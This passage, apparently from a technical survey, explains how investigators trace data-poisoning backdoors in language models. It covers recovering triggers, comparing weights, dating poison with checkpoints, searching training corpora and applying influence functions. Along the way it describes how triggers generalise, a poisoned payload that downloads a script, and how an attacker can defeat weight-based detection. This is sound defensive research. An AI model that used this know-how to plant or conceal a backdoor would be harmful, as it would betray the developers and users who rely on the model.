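A trigger that works may not appear in the poisoned documents. Hughes and colleagues trained one set of models on poisoned prompts containing phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested the models with "Joe Biden", which never occurred in the training data. In an 8-billion-parameter model with this backdoor, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked as triggers, with success rates of up to 97%. An investigator who recovered one of those names and searched the data for it would find none of the poisoned examples. After recovering a trigger,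 an investigator should therefore try variants of it and work out what the working ones have in common.

Triggers that describe a situation are even harder to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used tools that search a model's internal activity for triggers such as the year being 2028. The tools recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This changes the model's parameters, so an investigator should do it only on a copy.

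### Reading the trigger from weight changes

All these methods need many runs of a suspect model. Khilar avoids running it at all, by comparing its weights with those of the base model, the model from which someone fine-tuned it. If *W* is one of the matrices of numbers inside the model, the change is

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base)

Fine-tuning that links a payload to a particular token should change how the model's early layers respond to that token. Let Δ*W* be the change fine-tuning made to a weight matrix in one of these layers, and let *x*(*k*) be the trusted base model's internal representation of token *k* at the input to that matrix. The length of the vector Δ*W* *x*(*k*) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to *k*.

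Ranking tokens by this number alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore made several clean fine-tuned models, five plus a reference at minimum, and calculated how far each token's score in the suspect lay above its usual range:

*z*(*k*) = (score in the suspect − mean score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

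The method scans early layers and reports the word-like token with the highest *z* at any of them. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, and it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the fine-tuning examples, and the models were not trained further. A related test for whether a model had any backdoor at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both errors. The largest model tested had 0.5 billion parameters, so the method's performance on models of commercial size is unknown.

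An attacker who controls training can defeat the method by penalizing the trigger's score during training. When Khilar tested this, the backdoor still worked every time, and the method recovered neither of the two triggers. Someone who can only post web pages can't change the training objective, so this weakness matters less for poison from the web.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied weight changes in a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method translated the changes into words, and a word naming the payload ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Another version, used to find the trigger, ranked it first or second when the payload did not dominate the training data. However, the trigger ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A high rank therefore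 shows that fine-tuning taught the model to detect a token, but the investigator still has to test whether the token triggers any behavior.

Both studies assume that the base model was clean. If the poison was in the pretraining corpus, the comparison may miss it for a simple reason. Write the base model's parameters as θ₀ + *P*, where *P* is the poison's effect and θ₀ is everything else, and let *F* be the change from fine-tuning. Then

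(θ₀ + *P* + *F*) − (θ₀ + *P*) = *F*

The poison's effect is present in both models, so it cancels out. Some trace could remain in *F* because the poison affects the gradients during fine-tuning, but clean fine-tuning data that never mention the trigger probably change the model's response to it very little. This is an inference from the arithmetic that neither study tested. If it is right, a trigger that works in the finished model but leaves no trace in the weight changes is weak evidence that the poison was introduced before fine-tuning.

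### Dating the behaviour by checkpoints

An investigator who has a query and the checkpoints can test the checkpoints in order and look for the first one that shows the behaviour. If the developer also recorded the order of the data, the investigator can identify the documents that the model saw just before that checkpoint.

The Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Narrowing the search to one interval between these checkpoints would leave about a million sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens, which is 0.7% of the training data.

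The gain is largest if the attacker's documents entered training close together. If 250 poison documents were spread evenly over such a run, each interval would contain one or two. The behaviour would first appear when enough had accumulated, and most of the earlier poison would lie outside the interval the investigator was examining. Even so, a single poison document could supply wording to search for in the rest of the corpus.

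Dating the backdoor by when the payload first appears can also point to the wrong stage. Most of Hu and colleagues' models rarely produced the payload before clean SFT taught them the chat format, but at that stage the models also scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks in the same kind of test. A model that can't produce any sensible command in the test format is unlikely to produce the attacker's command, whether or not it has learned the backdoor. An investigator should therefore give each checkpoint harmless tasks of the same kind, and treat a missing payload as informative only if the model can do them.

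Unless the developer checks which training stage introduced the payload, they may wrongly blame clean SFT data. They can fine-tune the suspect base model on different data from a trusted source. If the payload still appears, the original SFT data were not needed to produce it. They can also fine-tune a base model known to be clean on the original SFT data. Hu and colleagues included this combination in their controls, and the payload never appeared.

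To find when during pretraining the poison entered, the developer could apply the same clean post-training to several pretraining checkpoints and test the resulting chat models. None of the pretraining experiments described above tried this, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone. The extra compute should be manageable. For Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, pretraining took 4.5 days on 16 processors and SFT took 7.7 hours on eight, so each extra SFT run would use about 3.6% as much compute as pretraining. SFT alone might be enough, because DPO and RL changed Hu and colleagues' results little. Still, early checkpoints may be too weak to show the payload even after fine-tuning, and results varied so much between training runs that the developer should repeat each test with several random seeds.

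Measuring the payload's probability takes less compute than sampling answers until the payload appears. The investigator feeds the model the trigger followed by the payload and multiplies the probabilities of the payload's tokens. Suppose this probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million between two checkpoints. Sampling 32 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no payload at either checkpoint, so it would miss the thousandfold increase.

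The investigator also needs the comparison with a neutral string here, because a model learning to write shell commands will assign more probability to all of them. Putting the trigger in plain text, such as a note or a manual page, would help too, because a pretrained model can continue plain text without knowing any chat format. Studies of planted opinions have measured probabilities at the end of training stages, but using probabilities to find when in pretraining a model learned a backdoor is untested. Measuring the probability of one exact command also misses variants that would do the same harm.

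### When documents matter

Training documents may have their effect at a different time from when the resulting behaviour becomes visible. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how the influence of training data changes during training. They trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants, and then mammals from birds. At the earlier stage, the example of a dog helped the network learn about a sparrow, since both are animals. Later, the same example made learning about the sparrow harder, because the network had to separate the two.

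Lee and colleagues checked these changes by retraining. They found that removing an example only during the period when its estimated influence peaked changed the result more than removing it at other times. If backdoors form in a similar way, an investigator who measures influence only in the finished model could miss important documents.

To measure influence at a checkpoint, they sample many slightly altered copies of the model and calculate

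influence of document *i* on φ = −Cov(ℓ*ᵢ*, φ)

Here ℓ*ᵢ* is the model's loss on the document, φ is the behaviour in the query, and Cov is their covariance across the copies. If copies that predict the document better also give the payload a higher probability, the document gets a positive score.

They also used the measure to follow abilities in Pythia models, including induction, in which a model continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The influence between tokens in such patterns began to strengthen after about 128 training steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate small language model, giving these patterns extra weight just as the ability began to form sped up its development more than doing so earlier.

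Some attribution methods add up a document's scores over many checkpoints. Lee and colleagues warn that positive and negative scores can then cancel. A document that scores +3 at one checkpoint and −3 at another would total zero, although it mattered at both. For tracing, it seems safer to keep each checkpoint's scores separate and look at the period when the payload's probability was rising.

Nishida and colleagues looked for general patterns of this kind in 18 Pythia configurations with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how far each example's update moved a model towards its final parameters. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts more later. Because the measure uses no query, it can't identify the documents that caused a particular behaviour. The study also shows how much accuracy an investigator loses by using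 saved checkpoints instead of the exact parameters at each step. In the smallest model, estimates from checkpoints had a correlation of 0.62 with exact values between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. Attribution from checkpoints is therefore likely to be less reliable for poison that the model saw early. Neither team planted any poison, and it is still unknown whether a backdoor forms during a distinct period of training.

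### Checking the training record

Using checkpoints to date the poisoning relies on the developer's record of which documents the model saw at each step. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check this record, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. An auditor repeats a step from the checkpoint just before it, using the training settings and the recorded batch of data, but updates only the last layer or layers to save time. If the resulting parameters differ from the developer's by more than honest runs normally differ from each other, the record is wrong.

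In tests on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the trainer fine-tuned on a poisoned batch but declared it clean. Checking only the last layer revealed the deception in most models when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, 50% of the batch had to be poisoned, though checking a few more layers improved detection. The check was up to three times faster than an ordinary training step. It also caught trainers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps.

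Poison from the web would usually be much more dilute. In Hu and colleagues' models, 0.1% of the tokens were poison, or about 800 in a batch of 786,000. Seddik and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their method requires the auditor to use the same hardware as the trainer. It also became less accurate when the auditor checked several steps together. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the auditor might have to repeat hundreds of full training steps to reach the one in question.

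More importantly, the method tests whether the developer used the data it declared, which may themselves be poisoned. The company with the gibberish problem trained on the attacker's pages without knowing it, so an accurate record of its training would pass. The check could still be useful if the company has kept the necessary records and suspects that an employee swapped some data, or that its stored corpus has changed since training. In either case, a search of the stored corpus could miss documents the model was trained on.

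## Searching the corpus for matching text

An investigator who has the trigger, or examples of the payload, can search the stored corpus for either. A text search doesn't require gradients or even a copy of the model, but the documents it finds are only candidates.

### Exact search

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine for corpora of trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the single word "banana", the order is:

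a (position 6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5), nana (3)

All occurrences of a string sit next to each other in this list. To find "an", the program checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the string, and repeats until it reaches "ana" and "anana". Each check halves the list, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 checks.

The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list. Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about 48 hours on one machine, using 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a string's occurrences took less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if the string was 1,000 tokens long. The engine can also retrieve the matching documents and combine search terms with AND and OR. Documents in their corpora averaged 857 tokens. If the company with the gibberish problem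 has documents of that average length, it would need about 6 terabytes to index its billion documents.

Because the index stores tokens, an exact search can miss a string that is in the corpus. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) note in *InfiniSearch* that a word can become a different token when a quotation mark comes directly before it. This matters for odd triggers, which may be joined directly to the text before them. The investigator can search for several variants or use an index of raw bytes, such as *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which takes up 44% of the size of the text. One machine indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days, and 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Searches are slower than with a token index, taking up to 0.4 seconds to count a string of ten characters or fewer and up to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters, but this is easily fast enough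 for an investigation.

### Starting from the model's answer

OLMoTrace takes a model's answer as its input, so the user doesn't have to choose a search term. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it on infini-gram for Ai2's open models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from all stages of training. It has five steps:

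1. Find the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Multiply the corpus frequencies of each passage's tokens, and keep the passages with the lowest products. These tend to be long or unusual. The tool keeps about one passage per 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten snippets for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge snippets from the same document.
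5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

The first three steps took 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors.

Liu and colleagues expect documents that share wording with an answer to have influenced it, but they call this a heuristic. They warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. For example, when Ruckdeschel and colleagues asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress people can develop from helping trauma victims, OLMoTrace matched part of the answer to a page about nicotine and caffeine because both contained the words "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety". *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping passages can also create a highlighted match that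 occurs in no document.

OLMoTrace is useful for tracing poison only in some cases. It searches for text from the model's response, but the trigger is usually in the prompt. In the gibberish attack, the poison documents contain random tokens and the model generates new ones, so the two would share only short sequences by chance. OLMoTrace would probably miss documents that a search for the trigger finds in milliseconds. If the payload is a fixed command, OLMoTrace could find it, but would return at most ten snippets per passage, however many poison documents there were.

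Matches also reveal little about the training stage unless the investigator accounts for the size of each stage. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), OLMoTrace matched OLMo 2's English answers to moral questions mostly to pretraining documents (96.4%), with 2.8% from post-training. Pretraining supplied about 97% of the indexed documents, while post-training supplied only 0.05%, so post-training documents appeared about 50 times as often as their share of the index would suggest. The midtraining index also leaves out sources that were already in the pretraining data, so a match labelled as pretraining may have appeared in both stages.

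### Ranking documents with BM25

If a search returns too many documents to read, the investigator needs to rank them. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that OLMoTrace uses in its last step, gives a document a higher score if it contains more of the query's words, especially rare ones:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* (1 − *b* + *b* *L*/*M*))

The sum runs over the words *t* in the query. Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *M* is the average length. The constants *k* and *b* are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. They limit how much repetition helps and how much length hurts. The inverse document frequency, IDF, measures a word's rarity. If *n* of *N* documents contain the word, then

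IDF(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Suppose the trigger is a path containing "anthropic" and the payload downloads a script. In a corpus of a million documents averaging 500 words, 1,000 documents contain "anthropic" and 50,000 contain "download", so the IDF values are 6.9 and 3.0. A search for both words might rank four documents like this:

| Document | Words | "anthropic" | "download" | Score |
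|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison: a short software note | 250 | 2 | 1 | 14.8 |
| Innocent: a news article about the company | 500 | 6 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Innocent: a software manual | 500 | 0 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Poison: a comment under a long article | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 |

The comment contains both words but ranks last because the formula penalizes the long article around it. If the investigator first cuts every page into passages of similar length, the passage with the comment scores about 9.9, assuming the IDF values stay the same. BM25 is also a common baseline for attribution methods, and sometimes outperforms them at finding the documents that state a fact.

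### Searching by meaning

BM25 can't connect "car" with "automobile". An embedding model can, because it turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The investigator embeds each passage in the corpus once, then embeds the query and ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the passage's vector **u** and the query's vector **v**, which is **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|).

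Embedding a whole corpus takes a lot of computing. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) estimates that an embedding model with *E* parameters needs 2*ET* operations to embed a corpus of *T* tokens, compared with 6*PT* to pretrain a model with *P* parameters on *T* tokens. By this estimate, embedding the corpus of a 32-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter embedder would take about 8% as much computing as pretraining did. Much smaller embedders exist and would need proportionally less.

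The search itself is faster. In *SQLite is Enough. Lexical, Semantic, and Hybrid Search with scrydb* (2026), comparing a query with heavily compressed vectors for 523,000 documents took 81.5 milliseconds. The time grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, so a billion documents would take about two and a half minutes on the same machine. Approximate indexes avoid comparing the query with every vector, but *The Commercial Tax* (2026) notes that they lose a little recall.

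InfiniSearch finds related wording without embedding the corpus. A language model generates synonyms and associated terms, infini-gram finds documents containing combinations of them, and small models rank the results. Ruckdeschel and colleagues tried it on OLMo 2's corpus with claims from the answer about vicarious trauma. When they ranked its results together with OLMoTrace's, the highest-ranked OLMoTrace document came 84th or 85th on average. This was a single case study, and the ranking measured relevance to the claims, not influence on the model.

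### From one document to a family

Once the investigator has found one poison document, near-duplicate search can find its relatives. A common method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and calculates the share of sequences that two texts have in common:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Linking every pair of documents whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold produces clusters. A cluster can contain clean documents, because a document can be linked to a poisoned one through a third document even when the two have little in common.

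Comparing whole pages would miss poisoned comments. Suppose two 1,000-word pages share only a planted comment of 38 words. They share 34 of their 1,958 five-word sequences, so their Jaccard similarity *J* is under 2%. Comparing passages, or searching for a distinctive phrase from the comment, would link the pages easily.

How many more suspect documents a search finds depends on how much the attacker varied the text. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts per pair of companies thousands of times, so searching for one example of each text would find all its exact copies. Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of their declarations, so searching for one of those might find few others.

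### Which search finds which poison

Exact search is the best choice when the trigger is a rare string, such as the word SUDO in angle brackets. It should find every document that still contains the string, and few of those documents should be clean. Embedding search is poorly suited to this case because a random string has no meaning for the vector to represent. If the investigator recovered only part of the trigger, searching for that part may turn up a poisoned document that contains the rest.

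If the trigger is an ordinary string, such as "anthropic", searching for it would return many innocent pages. But the payload in Hu and colleagues' attack fetches a script from the attacker's server, and the model must have learned the server's address from somewhere. The address is probably rare, which makes it a better search term. If the payload is ordinary too, the investigator can narrow the results with an AND search for the trigger and payload within a few words of each other, then rank them with BM25. Many innocent pages may still remain.

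When poisoned documents paraphrase a false claim, exact search finds only the copies that share the investigator's wording. Small changes can defeat it. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables in code stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first for longer snippets. Using embedding search or adding synonyms to the query should find more of the paraphrases, but also sincere statements of the same claim and pages that argue against it.

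Poisoned documents may not contain the text of the behaviour they cause. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, lists of numbers taught a model to answer a user called Michael in German. A search for German text, or for documents containing both "Michael" and German words, would find none of the lists. A search for "Michael" alone would find all 5,000 lists for him, but not the 100,000 lists for other users that the effect also depended on. Investigators should therefore search for the trigger and the payload separately before combining them. Even separate searches fail against Winter Soldier, a pretraining attack in which neither the secret prompt nor the response appears in the training data.

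Text search can also miss the sources of ordinary learning, because the documents a model learned from may not contain matching text. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training set and found that the model still learned the construction from related constructions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes influential examples that supported a model's answer without stating the relevant fact.

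Searching by the model's internal activity could help, since it doesn't require shared words. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, using models with 200 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on text in which they had inserted "deploy" as the trigger and "confidential" as the payload, with no later training. They then searched 12,900 documents, 100 of them poison, for activity similar to that produced by a prompt containing the trigger. Prompts with the trigger found more poison than prompts without it, but most of the top 100 results were still innocent. A web corpus would be far harder to search, because poison would make up much less of it than the 0.8% in this collection.

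### What the first search loses

Attribution methods need much more computing per document than text search, so investigators often search the corpus first and apply attribution only to the candidates they find. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, note that calculating gradients for every pretraining document would take as much computing as a full pass through the training data. They used embedding search to choose candidates, while earlier work used word overlap.

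A document outside the candidate set never gets a score, so

overall recall = recall of the search × recall of the later steps on the candidates

Suppose the corpus holds 250 poison documents and the search misses 40% of them, leaving 150. If an influence function then flags 90% of those, the investigator finds 135 of the original 250, a recall of 54%. A perfect influence function would raise recall only to 60%.

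The lost documents can also make a removal test misleading. If the company removes all 150 candidates and retrains, 100 poison documents remain, a number that did not work reliably in Anthropic's experiments. The backdoor might disappear, and the company might wrongly conclude that its corpus is clean. In an attack with half a million documents, losing 40% would leave 200,000 in the corpus. The backdoor might then survive, and the company could wrongly conclude that the documents it removed were harmless.

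Real searches can lose more than 40% of the relevant documents. On a benchmark of 301 questions, Ruckdeschel and colleagues found that InfiniSearch's expanded search terms matched 85% of the relevant documents on average, up from about 70% without expansion. But the expanded terms also matched millions of irrelevant documents, and after the system cut the list to 1,000 documents per question, only 39% of the relevant ones remained.

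Random sampling would be much worse. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences, which is reasonable for studying how influence functions behave. But a sample of 5 million of the company's billion documents would contain only one or two of the 250 poison documents.

Published attribution results often don't include this loss. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) states that its influence estimates cover only the retrieved part of the training data. An investigator can estimate the loss by writing new variants of a known poison document, adding them to a copy of the index, and counting how many the search misses. The estimate will be too low if the attacker's variants are more diverse than the investigator's.

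### If the corpus has changed

The investigator should search the text the model trained on. A search of the raw crawl will also return pages that the developer's filters removed before training, which can't have affected the model. With infini-gram, a developer that has indexed both the full crawl and the removed pages can subtract the removed pages' counts from the full crawl's without building a new index. Filtering the stored corpus after training is worse, because it may delete the documents that caused the behaviour.

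Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can hide copies of a poisoned document from a search. If it happened before training, the model may have been trained on only the stored copy, even if the attacker posted the document on many sites. The developer needs a record of the deleted copies to find the other sites. If it happened after training, a document that appeared thousands of times in the training data may now appear only once, and the investigator will underestimate how much poisoned text the model was trained on.

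If the developer has discarded the corpus, the investigator can search a public one that resembles it. For example, *Infini-gram mini* covers three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used an open corpus to study models whose pretraining data were not public. It concludes that such a search can identify the kind of content that may have shaped a model, but cannot show whether the model trained on a particular document. Finding a rare trigger in a public crawl would be a valuable lead, because it could show where the attacker had posted. Failing to find the trigger would be weak evidence that the original corpus lacked it, since the developer may have collected pages on different dates.

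## Influence functions carried back through fine-tuning

After a text search finds documents with matching words, an investigator can score each one with an influence function to estimate which of them affected the model. For a backdoor, the query is φ, the log-probability of the payload after the trigger minus its log-probability after a neutral string.

### One training stage

Influence functions come from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. To estimate the effect of deleting one document, *z*, without retraining, they give it a small extra weight ε and work out how the trained parameters respond:

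θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise *L*(θ) + ε ℓ(*z*, θ)

Here *L* is the average loss over all *n* training documents, and ℓ(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*. Each document already counts for 1/*n* of the average, so setting ε = −1/*n* removes *z*. The derivation has four steps:

1. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. With the extra weight, the gradient at the old minimum becomes ε∇ℓ(*z*), so the parameters have to move.
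2. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the gradient by about *H*Δ. *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records the curvature of the loss.
3. At the new minimum the two changes cancel: *H*Δ + ε∇ℓ(*z*) = 0. The parameters therefore move by Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*).
4. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query. With ε = −1/*n*,

change in φ if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) ∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

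Koh and Liang describe the Hessian term as the "resistance" of the other training examples. If many other documents constrain a parameter, the curvature is high and removing one document barely moves it, but one document can have a large effect if few others do. Resistance is probably low for a rare trigger, since hardly any innocent document contains it.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, its loss on a data point *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², and the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best parameter is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. At θ = 4, the gradient for the point 10 is −6, so the formula predicts that removing this point shifts the parameter by −6/5 = −1.2, to 2.8. The true mean of the other four points is 2.5. The estimate is off because removing one point in five is a large change. With a million points, the estimated shift would be off by about one part in a million.

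The derivation also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and that training reached it. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Language models don't meet them. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss often has flat directions, where *H*⁻¹ does not exist, or negatively curved ones, where it gives a step in the wrong direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. But Sindlinger and colleagues add that such remedies shift the estimate away from the effect of deleting a document and retraining.

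The assumption of a small change is a particular problem for poison. Removing one of 250 poison documents may change very little, and the sum of 250 small scores need not match the effect of removing the whole group. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* adds that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different counterfactuals, so an estimate for one doesn't carry over to another. A developer who substitutes other web pages for the poison is replacing data, not only removing it.

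The choice of φ also needs care if the backdoor is strong. When the model is almost certain to produce the payload after the trigger, the payload's log-probability is close to zero and hardly responds to small changes in the parameters. The neutral prompt then supplies most of the query's gradient, and the ranking mainly reflects which documents affect the payload's probability after that prompt. Using log-odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), in both terms should avoid this.

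### Adding a fine-tuning stage

An investigator could apply the single-stage formula to a fine-tuned model by calculating every gradient at the model's final parameters, but fine-tuning has moved those parameters even further from a minimum of the pretraining loss.

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si et al., 2020) derives a version for two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In the simpler case, the developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer. Removing a pretraining example changes the pretrained network, which affects the prediction both directly and by changing what the new layer learns.

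When fine-tuning updates every parameter, as it usually does in chat models, the derivation runs into a difficulty. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, and pretraining would leave no trace. In practice, a network settles near where it started. Chen and colleagues represent this with a penalty on distance from the pretrained parameters, and Bao and colleagues use the same idea for language models:

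θ_ft = the parameters that minimise *L*_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

The subscripts mark the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The developer never trained with this penalty. It is a mathematical stand-in for the fact that fine-tuning is fairly short and starts from θ_pt. The derivation then continues from the single-stage result:

1. Removing document *z* from *N* pretraining documents shifts the pretrained parameters by δ = (1/*N*) *H*_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ_pt).
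2. At the end of fine-tuning, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero: ∇*L*_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.
3. If the starting point moves by δ, the end point moves by some Δ that keeps this gradient at zero: *H*_ftΔ + α(Δ − δ) = 0. This gives Δ = α(*H*_ft + α*I*)⁻¹δ, where *I* is the identity matrix.
4. Multiplying by the query's gradient gives

change in φ ≈ (α/*N*) ∇φ(θ_ft)ᵀ (*H*_ft + α*I*)⁻¹ *H*_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ_pt)

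Read from left to right, the formula carries the query's gradient back through the curvature of fine-tuning, then that of pretraining, and combines it with the document's gradient. The document's gradient comes from the pretrained model and the query's from the fine-tuned one, so the method suits backdoors like those of Hu and colleagues, which barely showed before SFT.

### Constants, signs and comparisons between stages

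Bao and colleagues drop the factor α/*N* at the front because it multiplies every pretraining document's score by the same positive number, which doesn't change the documents' order. The α inside the inverse has to stay because it affects some directions in parameter space more than others.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to a document. Chen and colleagues measure the loss on a test example, so their highest positive scores belong to pretraining examples that made the prediction worse. With φ as the query and the removal formula above, a poison document should have a negative score, because removing it makes the payload less likely. Any of these conventions gives the same ranking if the investigator applies it to every document and reads the list from the correct end.

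Some other adjustments do change the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues divide each score by the lengths of the two gradients, so that a few documents with very large gradients don't dominate. This can reorder the list because gradient length varies between documents.

Dropping α also makes scores from different stages incomparable. An SFT example acts on the final parameters directly, so its formula contains neither α nor *H*_pt and divides by the number of SFT examples instead of *N*. Comparing the effect of a web page with that of an SFT example requires restoring all these factors. So does checking whether pretraining still matters at all, because a ranking without α has a clear top document even if fine-tuning has erased nearly all of the effect.

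### How much of a shift survives

With a single parameter, the fine-tuning part of the formula reduces to one fraction. If *h* is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, a shift in the pretrained value is multiplied by

α / (*h* + α)

Suppose α = 1 and removing a document shifts the pretrained value by 0.5. At *h* = 9, the fraction is 1/10, so the fine-tuned value shifts by only 0.05. At *h* = 0, the fine-tuning data do not constrain the parameter, so the full shift of 0.5 remains.

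Each further stage multiplies the shift again. If SFT and DPO both have *h* = 9 and α = 1, 10% of the shift survives each stage and 1% survives both. These values are illustrative, since nobody has estimated them for a poisoned language model. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues tested this extension beyond one fine-tuning stage.

In a real network, the same thing happens separately along each direction in parameter space. The loss on clean SFT data that never mention the trigger is probably almost flat along the direction that controls the triggered behaviour, but strongly curved along directions that affect ordinary answers. This would explain why a backdoor can survive when other traces of pretraining fade, but the studies of poisoned pretraining did not measure the curvature.

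Chen and colleagues did find the expected fading in a small image classifier. When they tripled both the fine-tuning examples and the training steps, the average size of the pretraining examples' scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15.

The formula assumes that the fine-tuning examples stay the same when the starting point changes. This assumption doesn't hold in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples. If removing a web page made the payload slightly rarer, fewer of the sampled answers would contain it, and the checker would score a different set. The page therefore affects the RL stage's data as well as its starting point, and the formula has no term for the effect on the data. DPO raises a milder version of the problem, because its loss compares the model with a reference copy, usually the model from before DPO.

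RL can also amplify a behaviour, as it did in Lai and colleagues' experiments with backdoors planted during SFT. In the calculation, negative curvature can enlarge a parameter shift. With α = 1, for example, a curvature of −0.5 would double it. But the standard approximations to the curvature exclude negative values, so in practice the calculation can only preserve or shrink a shift.

### Making the curvature manageable

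The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. For *n* examples and *p* parameters, forming and inverting it takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations. Koh and Liang avoided storing it by using iterative methods, which repeatedly multiply the Hessian by a vector. These remain slow for large models, so Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It simplifies the problem in stages:

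1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which averages products of gradients and never has negative curvature. Add damping so that it has an inverse.
2. Treat each weight matrix in the network separately, ignoring interactions between them.
3. For each weight matrix, record how its inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Combining these two small tables (by a Kronecker product) approximates the large one.
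4. Find the natural axes, or eigenvectors, of the two small tables, and measure how much the gradients really vary along each combination of axes. These measurements replace the cruder values from step 3.

A program applies the inverse by rotating a gradient onto these axes, dividing each entry by the measured variation plus the damping, and rotating the result back. For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature table would have a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores three million numbers.

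That is still three times the size of the weight matrix. In the GPT-NeoX design that Bao and colleagues analyse, the ratio is 3 for the attention layers and 5.25 for the wider feed-forward layers. The two-stage formula needs one set of these numbers for the pretrained model and another for the fine-tuned model. At these ratios, a 32-billion-parameter model would need roughly 100 to 170 billion stored numbers per stage. Computing each set requires two passes over a sample of that stage's data, plus finding the eigenvectors. Sindlinger and colleagues skipped the second pass, which supplies the correction in step 4, because in their experience it did not clearly improve attribution.

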